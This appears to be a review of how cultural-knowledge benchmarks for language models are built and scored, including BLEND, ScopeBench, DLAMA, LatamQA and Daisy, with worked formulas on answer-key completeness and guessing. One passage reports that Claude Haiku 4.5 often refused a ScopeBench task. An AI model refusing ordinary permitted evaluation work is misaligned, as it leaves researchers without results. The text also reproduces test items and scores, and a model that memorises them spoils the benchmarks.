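| Model B | 55% | 35% | 10% | 55% | 95% |

The two scoring rules rank the models in opposite orders. *Whose Norms?* found that models can match the majority's choice without matching how divided people are, and it recommends reporting both measures.

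Estimating what share of people give a particular answer takes far more respondents than most questionnaires have. Researchers would need a random sample of about 370 people to estimate a share of 60 per cent to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. With five annotators, they can establish that an answer exists but not how common it is.

A question can also name the group it concerns. Madhusudan and colleagues turned their general question about gifts for new parents into "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" The answer is bangles. They produced 1,630 such questions.

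The researchers also wrote 79 multiple-choice questions that did not name a region and offered different regions' answers as options. Each option was true of some part of India, so they recorded which region a model's choice came from instead of marking it right or wrong. A model with no preference would choose each region about 20 per cent of the time. The eight models chose Central India 25 to 29 per cent of the time and West India 13 to 18 per cent. A question with several right answers can show which group a model treats as the default.

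Some variation remains even when the group is named. "South India" includes several states with their own languages and festivals, and people within each state differ by religion, caste and whether they live in a town. If researchers divided the five regions by two religions and by town and countryside, they would have 20 groups and need 100 annotators to keep five in each.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman suggest deciding which differences matter by starting from the product and its users, as companies do when they adapt software for another country. For a medical chatbot, how well users understand medical language may matter more than their nationality.

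### Whether models know how widely a norm applies

A model that knows a custom may still be wrong about who follows it. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 3,323 norms. Of these, 2,348 are "specific" norms from 49 countries, such as the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The other 975 are "universal" norms, such as the ban on torture, and come from sources that include human-rights treaties and medical ethics. Three annotators reviewed each norm, and at least two had to confirm its label.

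Liang and colleagues gave 21 models four tasks. In the first, the model labels a norm as universal or specific. In the second, it chooses the norm's origin from four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". In the third, it judges each of the four countries separately. In the fourth, it assesses a false statement about the norm's scope without being told that it is false. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, grades the reply. The table gives the range of error rates across models.

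| Task | Specific norm given too wide a scope | Universal norm given too narrow a scope |
|---|---|---|
| Label the norm | 1–8% | 0.2–70% |
| Choose from six options | 2–13% | 1–22% |
| Judge each country separately | 3–33% | 0–2% |
| Assess a false statement | 4–17% | 48–87% |

The last row leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task. Overall, the other 20 models accepted a false statement or gave further wrong guidance in 29 to 51 per cent of replies. Accuracy at labelling norms did not predict how often a model gave these bad replies when assessing statements (the correlation was 0.09). All 21 models predate the strongest systems of late 2026.

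The main error depended on the format. Models often labelled universal norms as specific, but when they judged countries one at a time, they more often linked a specific norm to an extra country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) also found that models overstated how widely norms are shared. Across 150 scenarios, the differences between societies in four models' estimates were less than half as large as those in surveys.

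The single-answer objection also applies to ScopeBench itself. It assigns each specific norm to one source country and counts a link to any other country as an error. But people in Japan also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, so a model that links the norm to both China and Japan is right. All 21 models wrongly linked norms to countries in the same region more often than to countries elsewhere. Liang and colleagues attribute this to imprecise knowledge of neighbouring cultures, but some of the neighbours probably do share the norm. For the same reason, some of the "false" statements that move a norm to a neighbouring country may be true.

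ScopeBench also leaves out many of the cases that concern the critics. It excluded 1,022 of 4,345 candidate norms because their labels did not get two votes. These included customs of hospitality, respect for family, and religious rules about food. A Muslim dietary rule fits neither label well, because it binds people in many countries but not everybody in any of them. The labels apply at the country level, so a high score does not show that a model can tell a national custom from a local or religious one.

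### Criteria written by communities

Johnson and colleagues replaced the answer key with criteria that community members helped write. The criteria were for judging AI-generated images of objects that matter to three communities: a guide cane and an electronic braille notetaker for blind and partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, the snake boat and a white and gold sari for residents of Kerala, and a board game and a drum for residents of Tamil Nadu.

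In hour-long online workshops, participants described what each object should look like and how an image should not show it. The researchers turned these descriptions into a rubric for scoring images. They then had an AI model apply the rubric to new images and found several limitations in such automatic judges.

A rubric allows for many right answers, since very different pictures of a guide cane can all meet the criteria. Unlike an answer key, it also separates deciding what counts as a good depiction from deciding how to score one. People with no technical training can take part in the first decision. The project also shows that a community does not have to be a country, because blind people in Britain share objects and experiences that most other British people do not.

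Johnson and colleagues treated the participants as experts in their own experience, not as representatives of everyone in Kerala or every blind person. This is more modest than labelling five people's answers "Ethiopia", but the researchers still had to choose whom to ask, and other participants might have written different criteria. The researchers, some of whom were members of these communities, also chose the objects.

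### Variation that tests throw away

Wikidata can represent much of the variation that the critics describe. Editors can list several countries of origin for a dish and add details to each, called qualifiers, such as a period, a region or the name of someone who disputes the claim. They could record two dates for Christmas and state which churches use each.

Test builders often lose these details when they extract the data. The shortest form of a Wikidata query returns only the values of a property, without qualifiers, and if editors have marked one value as preferred, it omits the others. FmLAMA stores its facts as plain triples, which can't hold qualifiers. DLAMA does better because it collects every object Wikidata lists for a subject. Keeping qualifiers would take little work, but it would help only with variation that somebody has documented.

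Questionnaires record variation that nobody has published, but scoring can discard it. BLEND keeps the vote counts, so researchers can rescore models' old replies under a different rule, but its multiple-choice version uses only the answer with the most votes. CultureBank also records whether commenters disagree, but not which groups they belong to.

Other tests leave such disagreement out of the published key. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined the records behind a multilingual test in which two annotators answered each prompt. The annotators disagreed, with no further review, on 10.6 per cent of all prompts and 16.5 per cent of those in Arabic. In 98.7 per cent of these cases, the published key contained the first annotator's answer.

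Even a full record of votes may not show whether an answer given by only one annotator is a mistake or a minority's practice. Researchers could tell more easily if they recorded each annotator's region and religion. But when only five annotators come from a place, publishing those details could identify them. A larger panel would protect the annotators and improve the answer key.

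## How the choice of source changes a model's score

An incomplete answer key lowers a model's score even when the model's answers are true, and it can lower the score more for one country than for another. A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × completeness of the key

True accuracy is the share of questions to which the model gives a valid answer. Completeness is the share of valid answers that the key accepts. Suppose that a model gives valid answers 80 per cent of the time for each of two countries. The key accepts 90 per cent of valid answers for the first country but only 60 per cent for the second:

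first country: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

second country: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The model seems to know much more about the first country, although the whole gap of 24 points comes from the key.

The formula assumes that the model answers in its own words, that the key never accepts a false answer, and that a valid answer from the model is as likely to be in the key as any other valid answer. The last assumption is the least realistic, because models tend to give well-known answers and both Wikidata editors and annotators tend to record them. If the second country's key contains 60 per cent of all valid answers but 90 per cent of those the model gives, the score rises to 0.72 and the gap disappears. A model that names less famous dishes would lose more than the formula predicts.

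A key can also miss a valid answer because of how the answer is worded. In Ousidhoum and colleagues' SemEval competition, one team had people mark its system's short answers in Persian. They rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did. The scorer compares the dictionary forms of words and works poorly for languages with many word endings. If people had accepted, say, 78 per cent of the answers and the scorer 60 per cent, the key would have matched only 60/78, or about 77 per cent, of the valid ones.

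Incomplete keys distort comparisons between countries more than comparisons between models. If two models with true accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 answer the same questions about the second country, they score 0.48 and 0.36. The better model still ranks first, although its lead shrinks from 20 points to 12. But a model with a true accuracy of 0.7 for the first country and 0.8 for the second would score 0.63 and 0.48, which reverses the order of the countries. Incomplete keys may have had a similar effect in FmLAMA, where Iran fell from first place to twelfth after people rescored the answers.

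### Western facts and DLAMA's scores

The facts a source includes can change a model's score even if every answer in the key is correct and complete. *DLAMA* tested BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and several related models on its new facts and on mLAMA, a translated version of the older LAMA set. About 64 per cent of LAMA's facts concern Western countries. The table gives the percentage of facts for which a model ranked an accepted answer first. These scores are historical and useful here only as evidence about the tests.

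| Model and language of the questions | mLAMA | DLAMA (Arab and Western pair) | Arab facts only | Western facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, English | 37.9 | 29.6 | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| arBERT, Arabic | 24.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 23.0 |
| Multilingual BERT, English | 33.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 | 37.7 |
| Multilingual BERT, Arabic | 15.2 | 14.5 | 13.7 | 15.1 |

On mLAMA, the English model leads the Arabic one by 13.5 points. On the more balanced set, its lead is only 1.9 points. The team attributes such changes to mLAMA's bias towards Western facts, but its own figures show that the Western share explains little of BERT's fall. About 55 per cent of the facts in the new pair are Western. If the share were 64 per cent, as in LAMA, BERT would score

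0.636 × 31.3 + 0.364 × 27.5 ≈ 29.9

This is only 0.3 points higher than its actual score. Even on a test made up entirely of DLAMA's Western facts, it would score 31.3, well below 37.9. The same calculation accounts for about 0.9 of the 3.3 points arBERT gained.

The two sets must therefore differ in other ways. LAMA includes only answers that are a single token in English, which probably made it easier for an English model. Some of mLAMA's answers are also repetitive. French is the correct answer to 60 per cent of its questions about a person's native language, so a model could score 60 per cent on them by always answering "French".

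The mix of properties also affects the scores. Wikidata has few facts about Arab record labels, sister cities, television networks and genres, so these four properties make up 7 per cent of the Arab half but a quarter of the Western half. They are also difficult. BERT got only 7.5 per cent of the Western record labels right. The shortage of Arab facts therefore lowers BERT's Western average and makes the gap between its Western and Arab scores look smaller. Ten properties have 1,000 facts on each side. On these, BERT averages 38.9 per cent for Western facts and 28.9 for Arab ones, a gap of 10 points instead of the 3.8 in the table. The Arabic model's lead on Arab facts shrinks from 10.6 points to 7.6.

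Some correct answers may only reflect a model's tendency to give the same answer to many questions. When asked for the original language of a work, BERT was right about 88.9 per cent of the Western works and 36.1 per cent of the Arab ones. It answered "English" for 44.6 per cent of the Arab works, and the same tendency would have scored well on the Western works, nearly all of which were originally in English. BERT also tended to answer "Japan" when asked for a country of origin. This did not help with Arab or Western facts, but "Japan" is a correct answer to most such questions in DLAMA's Asian set. That may be one reason why BERT, an English model, scored 38.3 per cent on Asian facts and only 31.9 per cent on the Western facts paired with them.

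### Spain and Latin America in two kinds of test

Models seem to know more about Spain than about Latin America, both on BLEND, which takes its answers from people, and on LatamQA, which takes them from Wikipedia. In BLEND, Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 4.35 points lower for Mexico than for Spain when it answered in Spanish. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* used LatamQA's method to write questions about Spain as well. All nine models it tested did better on these than on the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. In Spanish, the gap ranged from 2.2 to 10.3 points and averaged 6.3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

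| Model | Spain, in Spanish | Latin America, in Spanish | Brazil, in Portuguese | Spain, in English | Latin America, in English | Brazil, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 80.5 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.0 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 76.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 74.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.2 | 76.1 |
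| Mistral Large | 87.6 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 86.4 | 81.8 | 83.0 |

Neither result is conclusive by itself. BLEND has 500 questions per country, so if GPT-4 got about three quarters of them right, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three points. The only Latin American country BLEND covers is Mexico, which is among the best documented.

LatamQA has thousands of questions, so chance is a minor concern, but the team collected the articles about Spain differently. Because Wikipedia has far more articles about Spanish culture, the team searched only three levels of subcategories instead of five. Articles near the top of the hierarchy probably cover better-known subjects, so questions about them should be easier. Food also makes up a larger share of the articles about Spain. The team could remove the difference in search depth by comparing Spain only with Latin American articles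 from the first three levels.

The agreement between the tests is still useful because these problems are unrelated. BLEND asked the same questions about both countries, so the depth of a Wikipedia category cannot explain its result. The direction of the gap therefore seems more trustworthy than its size.

### Why BLEND finds larger gaps

The 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79 per cent on short-answer questions for the United States, 69 for Spain, 51 for Iran, 42 for North Korea, 21 for Northern Nigeria and 12 for Ethiopia. Regional differences were much smaller on LatamQA, where GPT-4.1 mini scored 80.0 per cent for Brazil, 81.5 for Spanish-speaking Latin America and 88.0 for Spain.

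Much of the contrast comes from the choice of countries and languages. LatamQA compares places where people speak Spanish or Portuguese, two languages with a lot of text online. BLEND includes Ethiopia, and the 12 per cent figure is for questions in Amharic. A model that reads Amharic badly will fail these questions even if it could answer them in English.

The question format also changes the size of a gap. Suppose that a model knows a share K of the answers in a test with four options and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is

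K + (1 − K) / 4

Suppose a model can answer 80 per cent of the questions about one country and 40 per cent of those about another without seeing any options. If each question has four options and the model guesses at random when it can't answer, its expected scores are 85 and 55 per cent, so guessing alone reduces the gap from 40 points to 30. Seeing the options can reduce it further, because a model may select a correct answer that it could not have produced.

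GPT-4.1's results on the extended BLEND show how much language and format affect scores. Ousidhoum and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a baseline to compare the competitors with. All the scores below come from the newly collected answers.

| Country | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Bulgaria | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
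| Ecuador | 53.2 | 61.2 | 99.2 |
| Ireland (local language: Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

The gap between France and Morocco is 47 points for short answers in the local language, 24 for short answers in English and 12 for multiple choice. How well the model appears to do on Morocco therefore depends heavily on the question format and language. Ecuador is 25 points behind France on short answers in the local language but slightly ahead on multiple choice.

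The multiple-choice version also keeps only the questions with well-defined answers, which Myung and colleagues give as the reason models do better on it. The format affected how large the gaps looked, but it hardly changed the ranking of the original 16 places. The models' average scores for short answers and multiple choice in English had a correlation of 0.98.

The source also limits which subjects a test can cover, and no scoring rule can correct for this. BLEND has 500 questions about every place, however little has been written about it. LatamQA covers only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, so it draws on 4,893 articles about Mexico and 180 about Honduras. If Wikipedia has little on Honduran customs, the test has fewer questions about Honduras, but a model's score for Honduras does not fall. A model trained on the same Wikipedia could have learned almost nothing about those customs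 and still score well.

BLEND has the opposite problem, because its shared questionnaire can include questions that make little sense in some places. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) criticises it for asking about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. If a few annotators guess at such a question, their guesses become the answer key, and a model that correctly replies that there is no such dish loses a point.

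### The language of the question

LatamQA reports that all models perform better in the local language than in English, but its results support this in 23 of 27 comparisons. Three of the exceptions are on the questions about Brazil, where Llama 3.1 8B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 each scored less than one point higher in English, which is too little to mean much. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.5 per cent in English on the questions about Spain and 76.0 per cent in Spanish. The English questions were machine translations, so translation errors may have lowered the English scores.

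Myung and colleagues found that models did better in the local language when that language had plenty of text, such as Spanish or Chinese, and better in English when the local language was Azerbaijani, Sundanese or Amharic. The newer results for GPT-4.1 mostly fit this pattern. Of the 13 places with short-answer scores in both languages, the model scored higher in the local language for eight, including France and Japan, and higher in English for Ireland, the Basque Country, Sri Lanka, Morocco and Ecuador.

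GPT-4.1 handles Spanish well, yet it scored lower for Ecuador in Spanish than in English. The winning team's system did the opposite, scoring 69.8 per cent in Spanish and 58.6 in English. A likely explanation is that each language has its own answer key, with its own gaps. The scorer compares Spanish replies with the annotators' own words and English replies with a translated list. A model that uses a word common in Spain but not in Ecuador would lose points only in Spanish.

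The older mLAMA contains an extreme example of the same problem. When asked about people's religions, multilingual BERT was right 54.6 per cent of the time in Russian and 1.5 per cent in English. The English sentence, "X is affiliated with the Y religion", is most naturally completed with "Christian" or "Muslim", but the answer key usually contained "Christianity" or "Islam". This difference in word endings may explain almost all of the low English score.

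A question's language can also indicate which country the question is about. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,610 questions in 14 languages, set in realistic situations such as choosing flowers for somebody during a festival. The questions often don't name the country, so the model has to infer it from the language and other clues. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, scored 44.5 per cent on the original questions and 36.4 per cent on English translations. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation loses cultural nuance. A simpler explanation is that a question about a late-August festival no longer points to China once it is in English. BLEND names the country in every question, so its comparison of languages does not have this problem.

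Uzor and colleagues asked models 296 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as kinship, burials and proverbs, in both English and Igbo, which roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak. The effect of language depended greatly on the model. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.0 per cent in English to 46.1 in Igbo, and AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained for African languages, fell from 99.5 to 74.4, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only 1.1 points. Since the facts were the same in both languages, Llama's low score in Igbo mainly reflects how poorly it handles the language, but it would look like ignorance of the culture if the test were only in Igbo.

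### Facts that a model has already read

Developers almost always train language models on Wikipedia, so a model has probably seen the text used to make a test from Wikipedia articles. People also learn about other countries by reading, so this is a legitimate way to learn, but a good score may show only that the model remembers particular sentences. For example, it may remember the sentence that links a dish to the state of Puebla without having learned when people there eat it.

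However, *Daisy* (Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that models do not always do very well on tests made from Wikipedia. Its test is based on the Danish Culture Canon, an official list of 108 works that the Danish government published in 2006. The works range from a Bronze Age find to architecture and pop music. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, wrote questions from the Wikipedia page about each work, and a Danish annotator with a background in anthropology approved or corrected every question. The final test has 741 questions with short answers.

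Nielsen and colleagues tested five models that anyone can download. They scored replies with F1, which combines the share of the reply's words that are in the answer key with the share of the key's words that are in the reply. Out of a maximum of 1, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.27, and the worst, GPT-OSS 20B, averaged 0.11. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably recall facts about a small country even when those facts were in their training data.

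The published examples fit this explanation. Four of the five models correctly named Verner Panton as the designer of the Panton chair, which is world-famous and whose name contains the answer. Only Llama named Hans Christian Lumbye as the composer of "Telegrafgalop". Some questions ask for details such as the dimensions of a painting or the number of notes in a piece of music. Such a detail may appear only once or twice in the trillions of words used to train a model.

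However, the scoring rule makes the models look worse than they are. When Gemma wrote the questions, its instructions were to give people's full names, with the poet Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig as an example. The instructions to the tested models were to name people as Danish texts usually do, and Danish texts usually write "N.F.S. Grundtvig". If the annotator left the full name in the key, this correct reply has one of its two words in common with a key of four words:

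F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 + 1/4) ≈ 0.33

A model could therefore give a correct answer and earn only a third of a point. It is unclear how often this happened, but the scoring cannot explain the many replies that named the wrong person. Daisy is still good evidence that models cannot always recall a fact that is on Wikipedia. It is weaker evidence of how much the models knew, and it did not include the leading commercial models.

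LatamQA's questions also come from Wikipedia, but most of the models it tested got 70 to 88 per cent of them right. The models chose from four options, and Spanish has far more speakers and text than Danish. To separate the effects of question format and language, researchers could ask Daisy's questions with options, or LatamQA's without them.

Models can also learn the test itself, which is a more serious problem because the score then no longer measures knowledge of the culture. In the SemEval competition, two teams got perfect scores on Chinese-language short answers about China, which came from the original 2024 BLEND. Some systems also came close for Ethiopia and Algeria. On the newly collected answers, the best average was 59.5 per cent. Because of these results, Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some models, possibly including Gemini and GPT-5, had trained on the old data.

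The completeness formula strengthens this suspicion. The key accepts only the answers that about five people happened to give, so a model that has never seen it cannot expect a perfect score even if everything it says is true. It would have to match one of those people on every question, in a wording the scorer recognises. A perfect score on such a test is therefore a warning sign. This also applies to a system that looks up information in a collection of documents before replying, as the winning team's did, because the answers could have reached it that way.

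### Scores in 2026

Recent results on community-sourced tests range from 2 per cent to more than 97 per cent, and most of the differences come from how the tests work.

On the newly collected BLEND answers, the winning system in the short-answer track used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, and looked up regional information for each question. It averaged 59.5 per cent, the same as the older GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. In the multiple-choice track, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 per cent and the winner 94.8. The equal short-answer scores could mean that GPT-5.2 contained no more knowledge of these places than GPT-4.1, or that both systems were close to the highest score the answer key allows. Researchers could check this by asking a sixth native speaker in each place the same questions and scoring the replies by the same rule. If those speakers also averaged about 60 per cent, the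 test could no longer measure improvement in models.

CulturALL's best score was much lower, at 44.5 per cent, but Lin and colleagues made the test hard on purpose. They had annotators rewrite questions that were easy for models and dropped every question that all 15 tested configurations answered correctly. The score is therefore weak evidence of how models would do on ordinary questions. It also comes from 2025 models.

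The test is only partly community-sourced. Some questions came from older datasets, and others from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, which GPT-4o translated and turned into draft questions. The annotators for Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English were Chinese. The annotator for Japanese had studied the language for ten years but had lived in Japan for only one. Japanese was among the languages on which models did worst. The Japanese questions may be harder, but any mistakes an outsider made in the answer key would also lower scores.

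Uzor and colleagues published their Igbo study in October 2026 but tested older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. They asked the same 59 questions in two formats. In the open format, the models wrote explanations of two to four sentences, and a linguist who is a native Igbo speaker judged whether each was fully correct.

| Model | Correct choice among four options | Fully correct explanation |
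|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 2.3% |

Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching. The wrong options in their test may have made pattern matching easy. One question concerns a proverb about sharing within the extended family before the nuclear family. One of its wrong options describes dividing resources equally among individuals, regardless of family hierarchy. A model could reject this option because it sounds Western, without knowing the proverb.

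The open scores may also be too low. Only one person marked the answers, so nobody knows whether another Igbo speaker would have been as strict. The linguist gave separate marks for cultural accuracy and richness of detail, but the two marks were identical for all 1,415 answers. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be rich, but an accurate answer can still be brief, so the two marks may in practice have been a single judgement. Even so, the gap is more than 70 points, which is probably too large for strict marking alone to explain.

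When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the answers, its marks for language quality agreed closely with the linguist's (kappa 0.83), but its marks for cultural accuracy did not (kappa below 0.12). It gave higher marks than the linguist did, so relying on it would have made the models look better informed.

The most recent models appear in the May 2026 version of *Global PIQA*, which includes GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Some averaged more than 90 per cent, both on the questions that speakers wrote for their own languages and on the shared questions that avoid local customs. Stronger models are available in late 2026, so the averages are probably higher.

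The remaining gaps are mainly between languages. On the shared questions, Gemma 4 31B, the best downloadable model in the study, averaged 88.1 per cent for European languages and 60.5 per cent for sub-Saharan African languages. The commercial models had smaller gaps on average but still did badly in a few languages. In Ekpeye, spoken in Nigeria, the best of all the models got 33 per cent of the shared questions right, and each question had four options.

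Having two sets of questions makes it possible to see where language is not the main difficulty. In Lingala, a language of central Africa, the best model scored 92 per cent on the shared questions and 72 on the local ones. The true difference is larger, because the local questions have only two options and random guessing already gives 50 per cent. The share of answers that the model knew can be estimated by removing the effect of guessing:

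share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

shared questions: (0.92 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 89 per cent

local questions: (0.72 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 44 per cent

A similar calculation for Plateau Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, gives 93 and 52 per cent. In both cases, the model could evidently read the language but had trouble with questions about local life. The local questions vary in difficulty between languages, and because each language has only 100 of them, a score of 72 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference of 40 points or more, so the results for these two languages are some of the best recent evidence of a gap in cultural knowledge itself.
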